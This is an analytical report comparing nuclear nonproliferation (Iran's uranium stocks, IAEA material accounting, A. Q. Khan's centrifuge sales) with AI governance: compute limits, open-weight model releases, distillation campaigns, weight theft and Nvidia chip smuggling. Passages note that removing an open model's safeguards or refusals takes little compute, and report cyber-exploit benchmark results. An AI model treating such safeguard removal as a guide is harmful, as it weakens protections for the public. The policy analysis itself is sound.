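Wood and colleagues note that a centrifuge holds only a few grams of uranium gas, which an operator can flush out in less than an hour. Nearly all of a plant's product is therefore in storage cylinders, often in another building. Destroying the centrifuges prevents further enrichment, but the uranium already in the cylinders keeps its higher share of uranium-235. Radioactive decay makes no practical difference, because uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years.

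The separative-work formula gives the amount of work that went into enriching the stock. The table applies it to the uranium Iran held as hexafluoride, the form that centrifuges use, and assumes that the feed was natural uranium and the waste contained 0.3% uranium-235. The last column shows how much of the work needed to reach 90% enrichment is complete at each level.

| Enrichment (up to) | Iran's stock, June 2025 | SWU per kg | SWU in the stock | Share of the work towards 90% |
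|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 1.7 | 4,000 | 46% |
| 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 7.1 | 42,900 | 71% |
| 20% | 184.1 kg | 38.0 | 7,000 | 90% |
| 60% | 440.9 kg | 124.5 | 54,900 | 98% |

The IAEA gives only the upper limit of each enrichment band, so the true amounts of separative work are somewhat lower. Even so, the 60% uranium accounts for less than 5% of the mass but about half of the separative work.

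Most of the work comes early because a plant starts with so much unwanted uranium-238. Making 1 kg of 90% uranium takes about 214 kg of natural uranium. By the time the material reaches 5%, only 19 kg is left to process, and at 60% only 1.5 kg. (The earlier estimate for 3.5% reactor fuel, 138 of 192 SWU, assumed richer waste in the second step, so it is not directly comparable with these shares.)

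Making a significant quantity of uranium-235 in 90% enriched uranium takes about 5,300 separative work units (SWU) from natural uranium, but only about 130 SWU from uranium already at 60%. A plant starting from 60% uranium could therefore make it in the same time with roughly a fortieth of the capacity. Centrifuge plants are already hard to find, and a state with a large stock of 60% uranium needs only a very small one.

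The damage to the plants still matters, because a state needs some working centrifuges to enrich uranium from 60% to 90%. Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told Scientific American that the 2025 strikes had set the enrichment programme back. The Institute for Science and International Security, the think tank that counted the lost centrifuges, saw no identifiable route to weapons-grade uranium at the damaged plants, but its assessment covers only those plants. The IAEA has had no access since February 2021 to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, so it cannot say how many are left elsewhere. Nobody outside Iran has established whether the Isfahan plant ever operated.

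### How inspectors lose track

Inspectors can keep accounts of uranium because ordinary handling neither creates nor destroys it. At the end of each accounting period they calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what arrived or was produced, Y is what left, and PE is the stock inspectors find at the end. Apart from measurement errors and losses in the equipment, MUF should be zero. A similar balance holds for uranium-235 alone. An operator who enriches uranium in secret also produces depleted waste, so hiding only the product does not balance the accounts.

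Measuring every cylinder at every visit would take too long, so inspectors seal containers and install cameras. If the seals are intact and the recordings complete, inspectors can rely on the last measurement. The IAEA calls this unbroken record continuity of knowledge. The agency aims to be able to detect the loss of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. Its check of Iran's stock was overdue by the end of July 2025. When Murphy reported on the board meeting of 19 November 2026, inspectors had been without a continuous record for 17 months.

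For Iran, the agency now has a good estimate of only one term in the equation, the beginning inventory (PB). It does not know the additions (X), because the Isfahan plant or some other facility may have enriched more uranium. It does not know the removals (Y), because Iran may have moved some of the stock and the bombing may have scattered some of it. Inspectors could measure the ending inventory (PE) only if Iran let them in and told them where to look. The safeguards agreement requires Iran to provide a special report on its nuclear material after an event such as an attack, but Iran has not provided one.

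Such a report would still be useful even now, because inspectors could check it against the uranium itself. If Iran showed inspectors cylinders containing 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, they could weigh the cylinders, measure the enrichment and fill most of the gap in the record without knowing where the cylinders had been. They would still have to check whether Iran had enriched more uranium in the meantime.

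A partial recovery would be much harder to interpret. About 42 kg of 60% uranium contains a significant quantity of uranium-235, so inspectors could find 90% of the stock and the missing uranium could still be enough for a bomb. Iran might say the rest was under rubble, which could be true. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) lists Fordow, an older tunnel at Natanz and nearby Pickaxe Mountain as other places where material may be entombed. It also criticises the IAEA for telling member states less about possible locations than Grossi has told journalists.

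### Computing time cannot be saved

Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume that the developer gets 40% of their full speed. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

That is more than three times California's threshold. If the chips stand idle for those 100 days instead, the developer loses this computing time for good, because the chips cannot run at double speed for the next 100 days. To catch up, the developer has to train for longer or find more chips.

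An idle centrifuge loses time just as an idle chip does. Iran's stored uranium is the product of centrifuge time it has already used. Saying that uranium keeps while compute perishes therefore compares the product of one industry with the machine time of another. If a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, the question is what remains after each has been used.

The difference still matters for a government that wants to limit future work. The total work available to a state or company after a limit begins is

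A = S + K × t

where S is the useful work it has stored, K is its remaining capacity and t is the time since the limit began. For Iran, K may be close to zero, but S is as much as 54,900 SWU in the 60% uranium alone. For a developer starting a new model from scratch, S is zero. If an agreement cut the developer in the example from 100,000 chips to 10,000, the time needed to perform 10^26 FLOP would rise at once from 29 days to 289. Inspectors would not have to search for FLOP that the developer had saved up beforehand, because there could be none.

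A limit on chip capacity therefore takes effect faster than a limit on centrifuges, if it covers all of a developer's chips. Announcing the limit well in advance would weaken it, because developers could train as much as possible before the deadline and keep the resulting models.

### Chips in a warehouse

A developer cannot store computing time but can hoard the chips that produce it. How long a hoard would remain useful depends on how quickly the chips fail and how quickly better ones replace them.

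Meta trained its Llama 3 model on as many as 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Over 54 days, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed about 59% of them to problems with the chips, including their memory. That is roughly 250 problems, or 1.5% of the chips. At the same rate, about 10% of the chips would have a problem within a year. Many of these faults did not destroy the chip, so fewer chips probably failed permanently. Chips in storage should last longer because they avoid the heat and electrical stress of constant use.

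Most chips probably become uneconomic before they break. In 2025 the largest cloud companies wrote off their servers over roughly five to six years, and Amazon had just shortened its estimate for some of them from six years to five because AI technology was changing fast. These are accounting estimates, not measurements of hardware lifespan. If energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a five-year-old chip uses about 5.4 times as much electricity per operation as a new one. That gives a company with limited electricity good reason to replace it, but a government that has hoarded chips because it expects to lose access to new ones would accept the higher electricity bill.

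Better algorithms also make old chips more useful. Suppose 10% of a hoard fails each year and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After t years, the hoard can do as much as its original capacity multiplied by

(0.9 × 3)^t

could have done with the original methods. After three years the multiplier is about 20. Over the same period, the largest training runs would grow 125-fold if they kept growing fivefold a year, so the hoard would fall to about 0.6% of its original size relative to the frontier. An old hoard is therefore of little help to a state that wants the best model, but it becomes more of a concern if the danger comes from reaching a fixed level of capability. The calculation assumes that the owner can get the newer methods and that they work on old hardware.

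A stock of chips is still less immediately useful than a stock of uranium at 60%. None of the computing has been done in advance, so the owner has to install the chips, supply them with power and wait for a training run to finish. With 100,000 of the chips in the example, reaching 10^26 FLOP would take 29 days after installation. Other governments might notice in that time, although a larger stock would shorten it.

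### Training that survives the data centre

The work done in a finished training run survives in the model's weights. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. If a fire or an attack destroyed the data centre where the developer trained it, the developer would lose the capacity to train the next model, much as Iran lost centrifuges, but a backup elsewhere would preserve the weights.

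Unfinished training can be kept too. Developers regularly save the weights in files called checkpoints so that a hardware failure does not force them to start again. If a cap on chips stopped a run that was 90% complete, the developer could later resume from the last checkpoint. For that model, S in the equation above is nine-tenths of the planned training compute, and the cap would slow only the remaining tenth.

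Some AI models resemble uranium enriched to 60%, in that nearly all the work is done and a small further step makes a large difference. For example, training DeepSeek's V3 took about 96% of the total chip time that went into R1-Zero, the much more capable model that DeepSeek made from V3 by reinforcement learning. The resemblance is only partial, because engineers can calculate the work needed to enrich uranium from 60% to 90%, but nobody knew in advance how much reinforcement learning would improve V3.

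Weights also lose value over time, unlike uranium. Highly enriched uranium from 1945 would be just as useful in a bomb today, but a company that trained a leading model in 2020 gains little advantage from it now. A state can feed enriched uranium from one plant into another, but a developer can carry over only part of what an old training run achieved, either by training the old model further or by using its output to train a different one. However, a model that is dangerous in itself does not become safer when better models appear.

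A limit on chips still partly restricts the use of finished models, because running them takes chips. A model with 100 billion weights needs 200 billion operations per token, so one chip from the example is fast enough to produce about 2,000 tokens a second, although the model may need several chips to fit in memory. A country that lost most of its chips could still run a few copies but might not be able to run millions. How much this reduces the danger depends on how many copies it takes to do harm.

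### What an AI account would have to track

AI inspectors could start by keeping a balance of computing time. The time available on a set of chips over any period equals the time spent on declared work, plus idle time, plus unexplained time. If inspectors know how many chips there are and what each declared job required, a large amount of unexplained time would be a warning sign.

Small errors in this account could hide a lot of computation. In the 100-day example, if the operator reports using 35% of the chips' full speed when the true figure is 40%, the report omits about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the European threshold. Inspectors face the same problem at large plutonium plants.

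A gap in monitoring is harder to repair for computing than for uranium. Returning inspectors can weigh a cylinder they have not seen for 17 months, but a chip keeps no physical trace of how many operations it performed or what they were for. The inspectors would have to rely on logs, which the operator might have altered, or on other evidence such as electricity records. From the number of chips, they could calculate only an upper limit on the operations performed. If they lost sight of the 100,000 chips for as long as the IAEA had lost sight of Iran's uranium by 19 November 2026, that limit would be about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for 18 training runs at California's threshold.

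The account would also have to cover what the computing time produced, including finished weights, checkpoints, and perhaps large collections of training data that other models generated, since such data can also carry past computation into a new model. An inspector could record each file's size and a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. But the equation for material unaccounted for works only because removing uranium from a place reduces the amount left there. Someone can copy a file of weights and leave the original untouched, so an inspector who finds every declared file in place still doesn't know how many copies exist elsewhere.

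## Stolen centrifuge designs and downloadable AI models

Centrifuge technology also spread through copying. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied blueprints in the Netherlands in the 1970s. He later sold designs and parts to customers who still needed years to build working machines, and one of them gave up. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 4 November 2026, it gave away a finished product that anyone with enough storage and chips could run within days.

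### Khan's customers

Khan was working for Urenco, a British, German and Dutch enrichment company, when India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. According to Wood and colleagues, the explosion prompted him to copy the company's centrifuge designs for Pakistan. He then returned home and used the designs and his European contacts to build the plant that enriched uranium for Pakistan's first bomb. Later he began selling old Pakistani parts and blueprints on the black market.

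Iran received its first centrifuge blueprints and components in 1987. It first ran tests with small amounts of uranium gas twelve years later, in 1999, and ran more in 2002. In April 2006 it began testing its first complete cascade, which had 164 machines. Technical difficulty explains only part of the nineteen years between the blueprints and the cascade, because Iran suspended its enrichment programme in November 2003 during negotiations and did not resume it until January 2006.

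Libya also bought from Khan. Britain and the United States then persuaded its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, to dismantle the programme, and most of the equipment went to the United States.

Iraq turned Khan down because it feared a sting operation. It had started its own secret programme in 1987 and made little progress until several disaffected German engineers helped it build a modified version of an old Urenco design. Iraq tested that machine just before the Gulf War of January 1991, less than four years after the programme began. Two countries are too few to prove much, and testing one machine is far easier than running a cascade. Still, the comparison suggests that people who knew how to build centrifuges helped more than drawings did.

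### Why a blueprint was not enough

A centrifuge has to spin as fast as its material allows. To a first approximation, the top speed at the edge of the rotor (the spinning tube) is

v = √(σ/ρ)

where σ is the material's tensile strength and ρ is its density. A material with twice the strength for its weight can spin about 1.4 times as fast. In practice, the separative work a centrifuge does rises roughly with the square of its speed, so the better material doubles the output. A buyer who cannot make the metal in the blueprint has to accept a slower machine or import the metal and risk discovery.

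A long rotor bends at certain speeds as it accelerates, and it can break apart if it stays at one of them too long. If the gas pressure is too high, some gas condenses on the wall, unbalances the rotor and makes it crash. Drawings show what to build, but technicians learn to avoid such failures mostly by building machines and breaking them.

The owner then needs many machines. If each of Iran's 164 centrifuges did 2 SWU a year, a generous figure for an early design, together they would need about 16 years to make one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium. A faster programme requires thousands of centrifuges running reliably, a large supply of uranium hexafluoride to feed them, and a separate team to design the bomb. This is compatible with Kemp's view that competent states could develop centrifuges without foreign help, because such states already have the skills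 that a blueprint leaves out.

In AI, the closest counterpart to a centrifuge blueprint is a published training method. A company that reads how a competitor trained its model still has to find the chips, data and engineers and carry out the training run. Someone who obtains the weights can skip these steps because the model is already trained.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro through its own apps on 23 October 2026 and published the weights twelve days later. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were available on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, a model with nearly 3 trillion weights. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company kept the same base model and used far more compute for post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of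 fields.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service or its partners. Moonshot reports a score of 65.7% on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points on a broader index, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for each of three other leading American models. No earlier open-weight model had come so close to the top.

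Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data because it did not want to extend what freely available models could do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
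| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight rival | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. They also lowered its score from above its open-weight rival's to below it. Moonshot therefore achieved its stated aim. But the public already had access to a model that did better on this test, so the cuts withheld little capability from anyone.

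Downloaders can also try to restore knowledge that a developer has removed, by training the model further on similar material. This is probably harder than getting the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which takes very little further training.

### What a downloader skips

At one byte per weight, a model the size of K3.1 Pro takes up about 3 terabytes. Downloading it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes less than seven hours. Apart from some setup time, that is how long someone with suitable hardware has to wait between deciding to acquire the technology and being able to use it, so it is the nearest equivalent to Iran's nineteen years.

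The developer has already paid for the training, and that cost does not rise with the number of users. The model with 100 billion weights discussed earlier took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A downloader who has it write a billion tokens performs about 2 × 10^20 operations, or one thirty-thousandth of the training compute. Neither that downloader nor the next one performs any of the training. By contrast, each additional uranium bomb takes about another 5,300 SWU of enrichment, starting from natural uranium.

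The developer also cannot take the model back. A company that offers a closed model can shut down a user's account, correct a fault or withdraw the model altogether. Moonshot could delete its files from Hugging Face, but every existing copy would keep working. Libya could show that it had given up its centrifuges by shipping them to the United States, but a person who promises to delete a file has no comparable way to prove that no copy remains.

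### American companies and Chinese models

Companies do much of the downloading for ordinary business reasons. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. The chairmen found that businesses choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise.

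Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operating expenses. Neither company had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one. Spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how far such models have spread. North Korea's orders for aluminium tubes revealed its interest in centrifuges, but a free download leaves no order for an intelligence service to find.

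In their foreword, the chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which spread through American telephone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) considers models harder to trace than equipment, because someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The recommendations include an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The list would help law-abiding companies find out which models they use, but it would not stop a criminal from using a downloaded copy.

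The chairmen also want a national effort to develop American models that companies can download. They are mainly concerned about dependence on China. If American developers followed this advice, more capable open-weight models would be in circulation. The United States once followed a similar logic when it exported weapons-grade fuel for research reactors, partly to win influence abroad. It could later ask for the fuel back, but developers cannot recall weights once others have downloaded them.

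Their evidence on cyberattacks is more relevant to the spread of dangerous capabilities. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which its own developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees estimate that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would take only a few thousand dollars of compute. They also cite public reports that an attacker who breached several of South Korea's largest banks that autumn used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

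### Distillation and theft

A developer that keeps its weights secret still sells the model's answers, and a competitor can distil the model by training its own model on those answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic accuses Chinese competitors of distilling other companies' models covertly and on an industrial scale. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed a campaign of 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba.

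If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the 151 million exchanges would total about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Distillation on this scale would not replace pretraining, but it is more useful in later stages of training, where a small amount of well-chosen data can teach a model to reason or write software. A distiller therefore still needs chips, but can skip some of the research and trial and error behind the original model.

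Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made broader accusations in a September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 became public in June and K3 was out by August, so Moonshot would have had about two months at most to do this.

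Outsiders have trouble checking these claims. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after DeepSeek first released R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they do not make this clear. The number of separate accusations makes it likely that large-scale distillation took place, though how much it contributed to any particular model remains uncertain.

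Unlike a download, distillation requires continued access to the original model, so its developer can interfere. The agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share information about them and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. A 90% cut to the campaign attributed to Alibaba would still have left about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as Anthropic had found alarming in February.

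Stealing the weights would give a competitor the whole model at once. In the first well-known leak, in early 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's original LLaMA model online about a week after Meta shared them with approved researchers. A theft may go unnoticed because the owner's file stays in place, as Urenco's blueprints did. Developers can reduce the risk by limiting who can reach the weights and how quickly data can leave the servers. This is easier for a file of several terabytes than for a small one. For a model like K3.1 Pro, whose developer publishes the weights, such precautions matter only until release.

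### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models using an Artificial Analysis index that allows comparisons over time. For each major open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

| Open-weight model | Year of release | Lag at release |
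|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 2026 | 175 days |

The lag grows between releases. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed and no open-weight model had beaten it. It scored 337 points on the index, compared with 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2.

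Other estimates are somewhat longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research group that rates models by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. It estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind, and cites an average of about four months from Epoch AI. In Mozilla's analysis, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that their tasks are longer by a factor of

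2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

The doubling time for open-weight models is only 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up with closed ones in about eleven months. This extrapolation is fragile because it is based on a small number of models, and closed developers could also speed up.

These figures probably understate the gap to the best models in existence, since developers may have private models that reached the same scores earlier. A model may also score misleadingly well on public tests if its developer trained it with those tests in mind. But people who worry about misuse care about what a determined user can do with the best downloadable model, and the comparison between Zhipu's model and Mythos Preview implies a lag of about five months even for a capability that an American developer had held back.

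### Chips still limit large-scale use

Raschka's lag is the time until a capability can be downloaded, but using it widely also takes hardware. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 3-terabyte model needs about 38 of them just to hold one copy. A university, a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could afford to rent that many, but a person with a laptop has to use a much smaller model.

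The number of chips needed then grows with the amount of work. One chip from the earlier examples can produce at most about 2,000 tokens a second with a model of 100 billion weights. If an AI agent generates 50 tokens a second, one chip can support 40 agents, and a million agents need 25,000 chips. Real systems need more chips because agents also process long documents and chips spend time moving data in and out of memory.

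Running a model can take more compute over its lifetime than training it did. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model does, so running it uses more compute in total once it has processed about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is about 30 trillion. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Fireworks, which runs models for others, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day across all its customers.

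A government that controls chips could therefore stop a rival from building a huge workforce of AI agents, even if the rival had downloaded the best open-weight model. It would have far less influence over small-scale use. Airbnb's 80,000 daily customer service exchanges, at 2,000 tokens each, come to about 1,850 tokens a second, which one chip from the example could just handle when running a model with 100 billion weights. If a large company's customer service needs so little, a few people planning a crime probably don't need much more. The supply of enriched uranium similarly limits how many bombs a state can build, but a state with less than one bomb's worth can't build any.

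### Keeping weights closed

Developers do not have to publish their weights, and the leading American companies keep their best models closed. According to the chairmen's report, Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, and some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The supply of powerful open-weight models could therefore shrink, although models already released would remain available.

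One developer's decision to stay closed has little effect if others can train a similar model. Suppose ten companies have the means and each has a 10% chance of publishing its weights. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

if they decide independently. With only two such companies, it would be 19%. Controls on training can help here by keeping the number of capable developers small. In AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn doubt that this would last, since export controls on chips encourage substitutes.

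Closing models also has drawbacks. Mozilla cites East African farmers who use a small model offline on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Most of these uses do not require the most powerful models, so withholding only those would preserve many of the benefits.

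### Time to adapt

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments cannot indefinitely prevent dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. She accepts that AI may soon make it much easier to attack infrastructure or create biological weapons. She is responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who propose to keep these capabilities from terrorists and other malicious users by tracking chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models.

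Her main reason is the falling cost of training a model to any fixed level of capability. She asks readers to imagine that bomb-makers needed less uranium, and less enriched uranium, every year. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants and large stocks, but eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective as training required less hardware.

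Toner suggests treating the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". If a closed model shows that AI will soon be able to help novices hack a power grid, operators can start securing the grid before such a model is available to everyone. For biological threats, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch for outbreaks and stockpile protective equipment. Better forecasts lengthen the buffer by giving earlier warning, and limited controls lengthen it by delaying the spread. Toner therefore supports some of the same measures as the people she criticises, but for a different purpose. Horowitz and Kahn reach a similar conclusion in AI Frontiers, where they describe export controls as a way to gain time that a government must then use.

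Recent measurements make this strategy look harder than it did when Toner proposed it. She wrote of a lag of months or years between closed models and their open equivalents, but the lags in Raschka's table range from two to six months. DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace a single AI model embedded in a larger system. A water company with old equipment and a small security team would probably need longer to defend itself against new kinds of attack, and a new vaccine could take years. The buffer may be too short for most of the measures on Toner's list unless the warning comes well before a closed model reaches the public.

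Toner admits that adaptation could fail if AI advances very quickly, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse by people. It does not apply to the danger that AI systems escape human control, or to efforts to monitor the largest training runs, where she thinks export controls are more realistic.

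When AI capabilities spread quickly, defenders have little time to prepare, which weakens the case for relying on adaptation. It does not strengthen the case for permanent control, because rapid spread undermines that too. An extra three months would matter more to defenders who have only three months than to those who have three years, so even a modest delay is valuable if someone uses the time.

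### Before and after release

Controls on training are most effective before anyone has trained the model, because there are no weights yet to steal or publish. After training, control depends on how well the developer secures the weights and whether it releases them. If it publishes the weights, limits on training can't take the model away from people who have downloaded it.

Limits on training can still slow down improvements that need a lot of compute. Moonshot used a large amount of extra compute to turn K3 into K3.1 Pro, which raised the score on the exploit test from 33.3% to 90.5% before the cuts to its training data. Someone who had downloaded K3 but had few chips could not have done the same. Almost anyone can still make changes that need little compute, such as stripping out safeguards, and a better training method could make today's compute-heavy improvements possible with little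 compute too. Limits on training also still apply to the next generation of models, and limits on chips apply to running any model at scale. Otherwise, controlling training works only before a model is released.

Governments have more options with uranium because they can still act after a plant has enriched it. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. No government can do anything similar to the copies of K3.1 Pro. The last useful time to test an open-weight model for dangerous capabilities is therefore before the developer uploads it. California's law sets no standard that a model must meet before release, so it leaves the release decision to the developer.

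## Counting chips as inspectors count uranium: Nvidia processors and China

Limits on training the next model, or on running one at scale, work only if governments know where the chips are. Governments could try to account for chips as the IAEA accounts for uranium. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips out of China without a register of where they are. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee he believed that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had never acknowledged this in public before. He did not say how many chips had been smuggled, and the high end of the most detailed independent estimate is more than five times the low end.

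### What the United States restricts

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits. Since then, sellers have also needed a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate.

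The United States has since both tightened and loosened its chip export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced. In April 2025 the Trump administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. It lifted the requirement in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip.

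The largest relaxation came in January 2026. Under the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal as before. The conditions in the Federal Register cap a seller's shipments of a product to China at half of what it supplies to US customers. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. However, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November.

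The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, with an exception for American-owned companies if the seller reports the shipment. Before the rule, a Chinese company could generally rent chips in a foreign data centre even if nobody could legally sell it the same chips. Suppliers now also need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies.

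The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so

TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

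and the threshold corresponds to about 760 H100s. If those chips achieved 40% of a full speed of 10^15 operations a second, as in the earlier example, they would need about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. The limit on rental is therefore quite strict. Data centres that already exceed it have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

### Proof, allegation and estimate

Courts have established only a small part of what investigators suspect. In October 2025, a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export. The US Justice Department says the owner and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips (Axios, *DOJ*, 2025). Officials seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash (US Justice Department, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*).

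A much larger case is still open. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant.

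The Senate hearing focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia servers and rented them to Chinese customers. US officials suspect that some of its chips went to China, which Megaspeed denies. Huang testified that he learned of a government investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List of companies that face export restrictions, but a listing is an administrative decision and does not prove smuggling. McGuire considers the number of diverted chips the most important question of the week's hearings and says Huang could not or would not answer it (*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*,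 2026).

Megaspeed also offers a rare example of someone trying to balance the books for chips. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. With no opening stock and no declared removals, the IAEA's formula for material unaccounted for gives

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips

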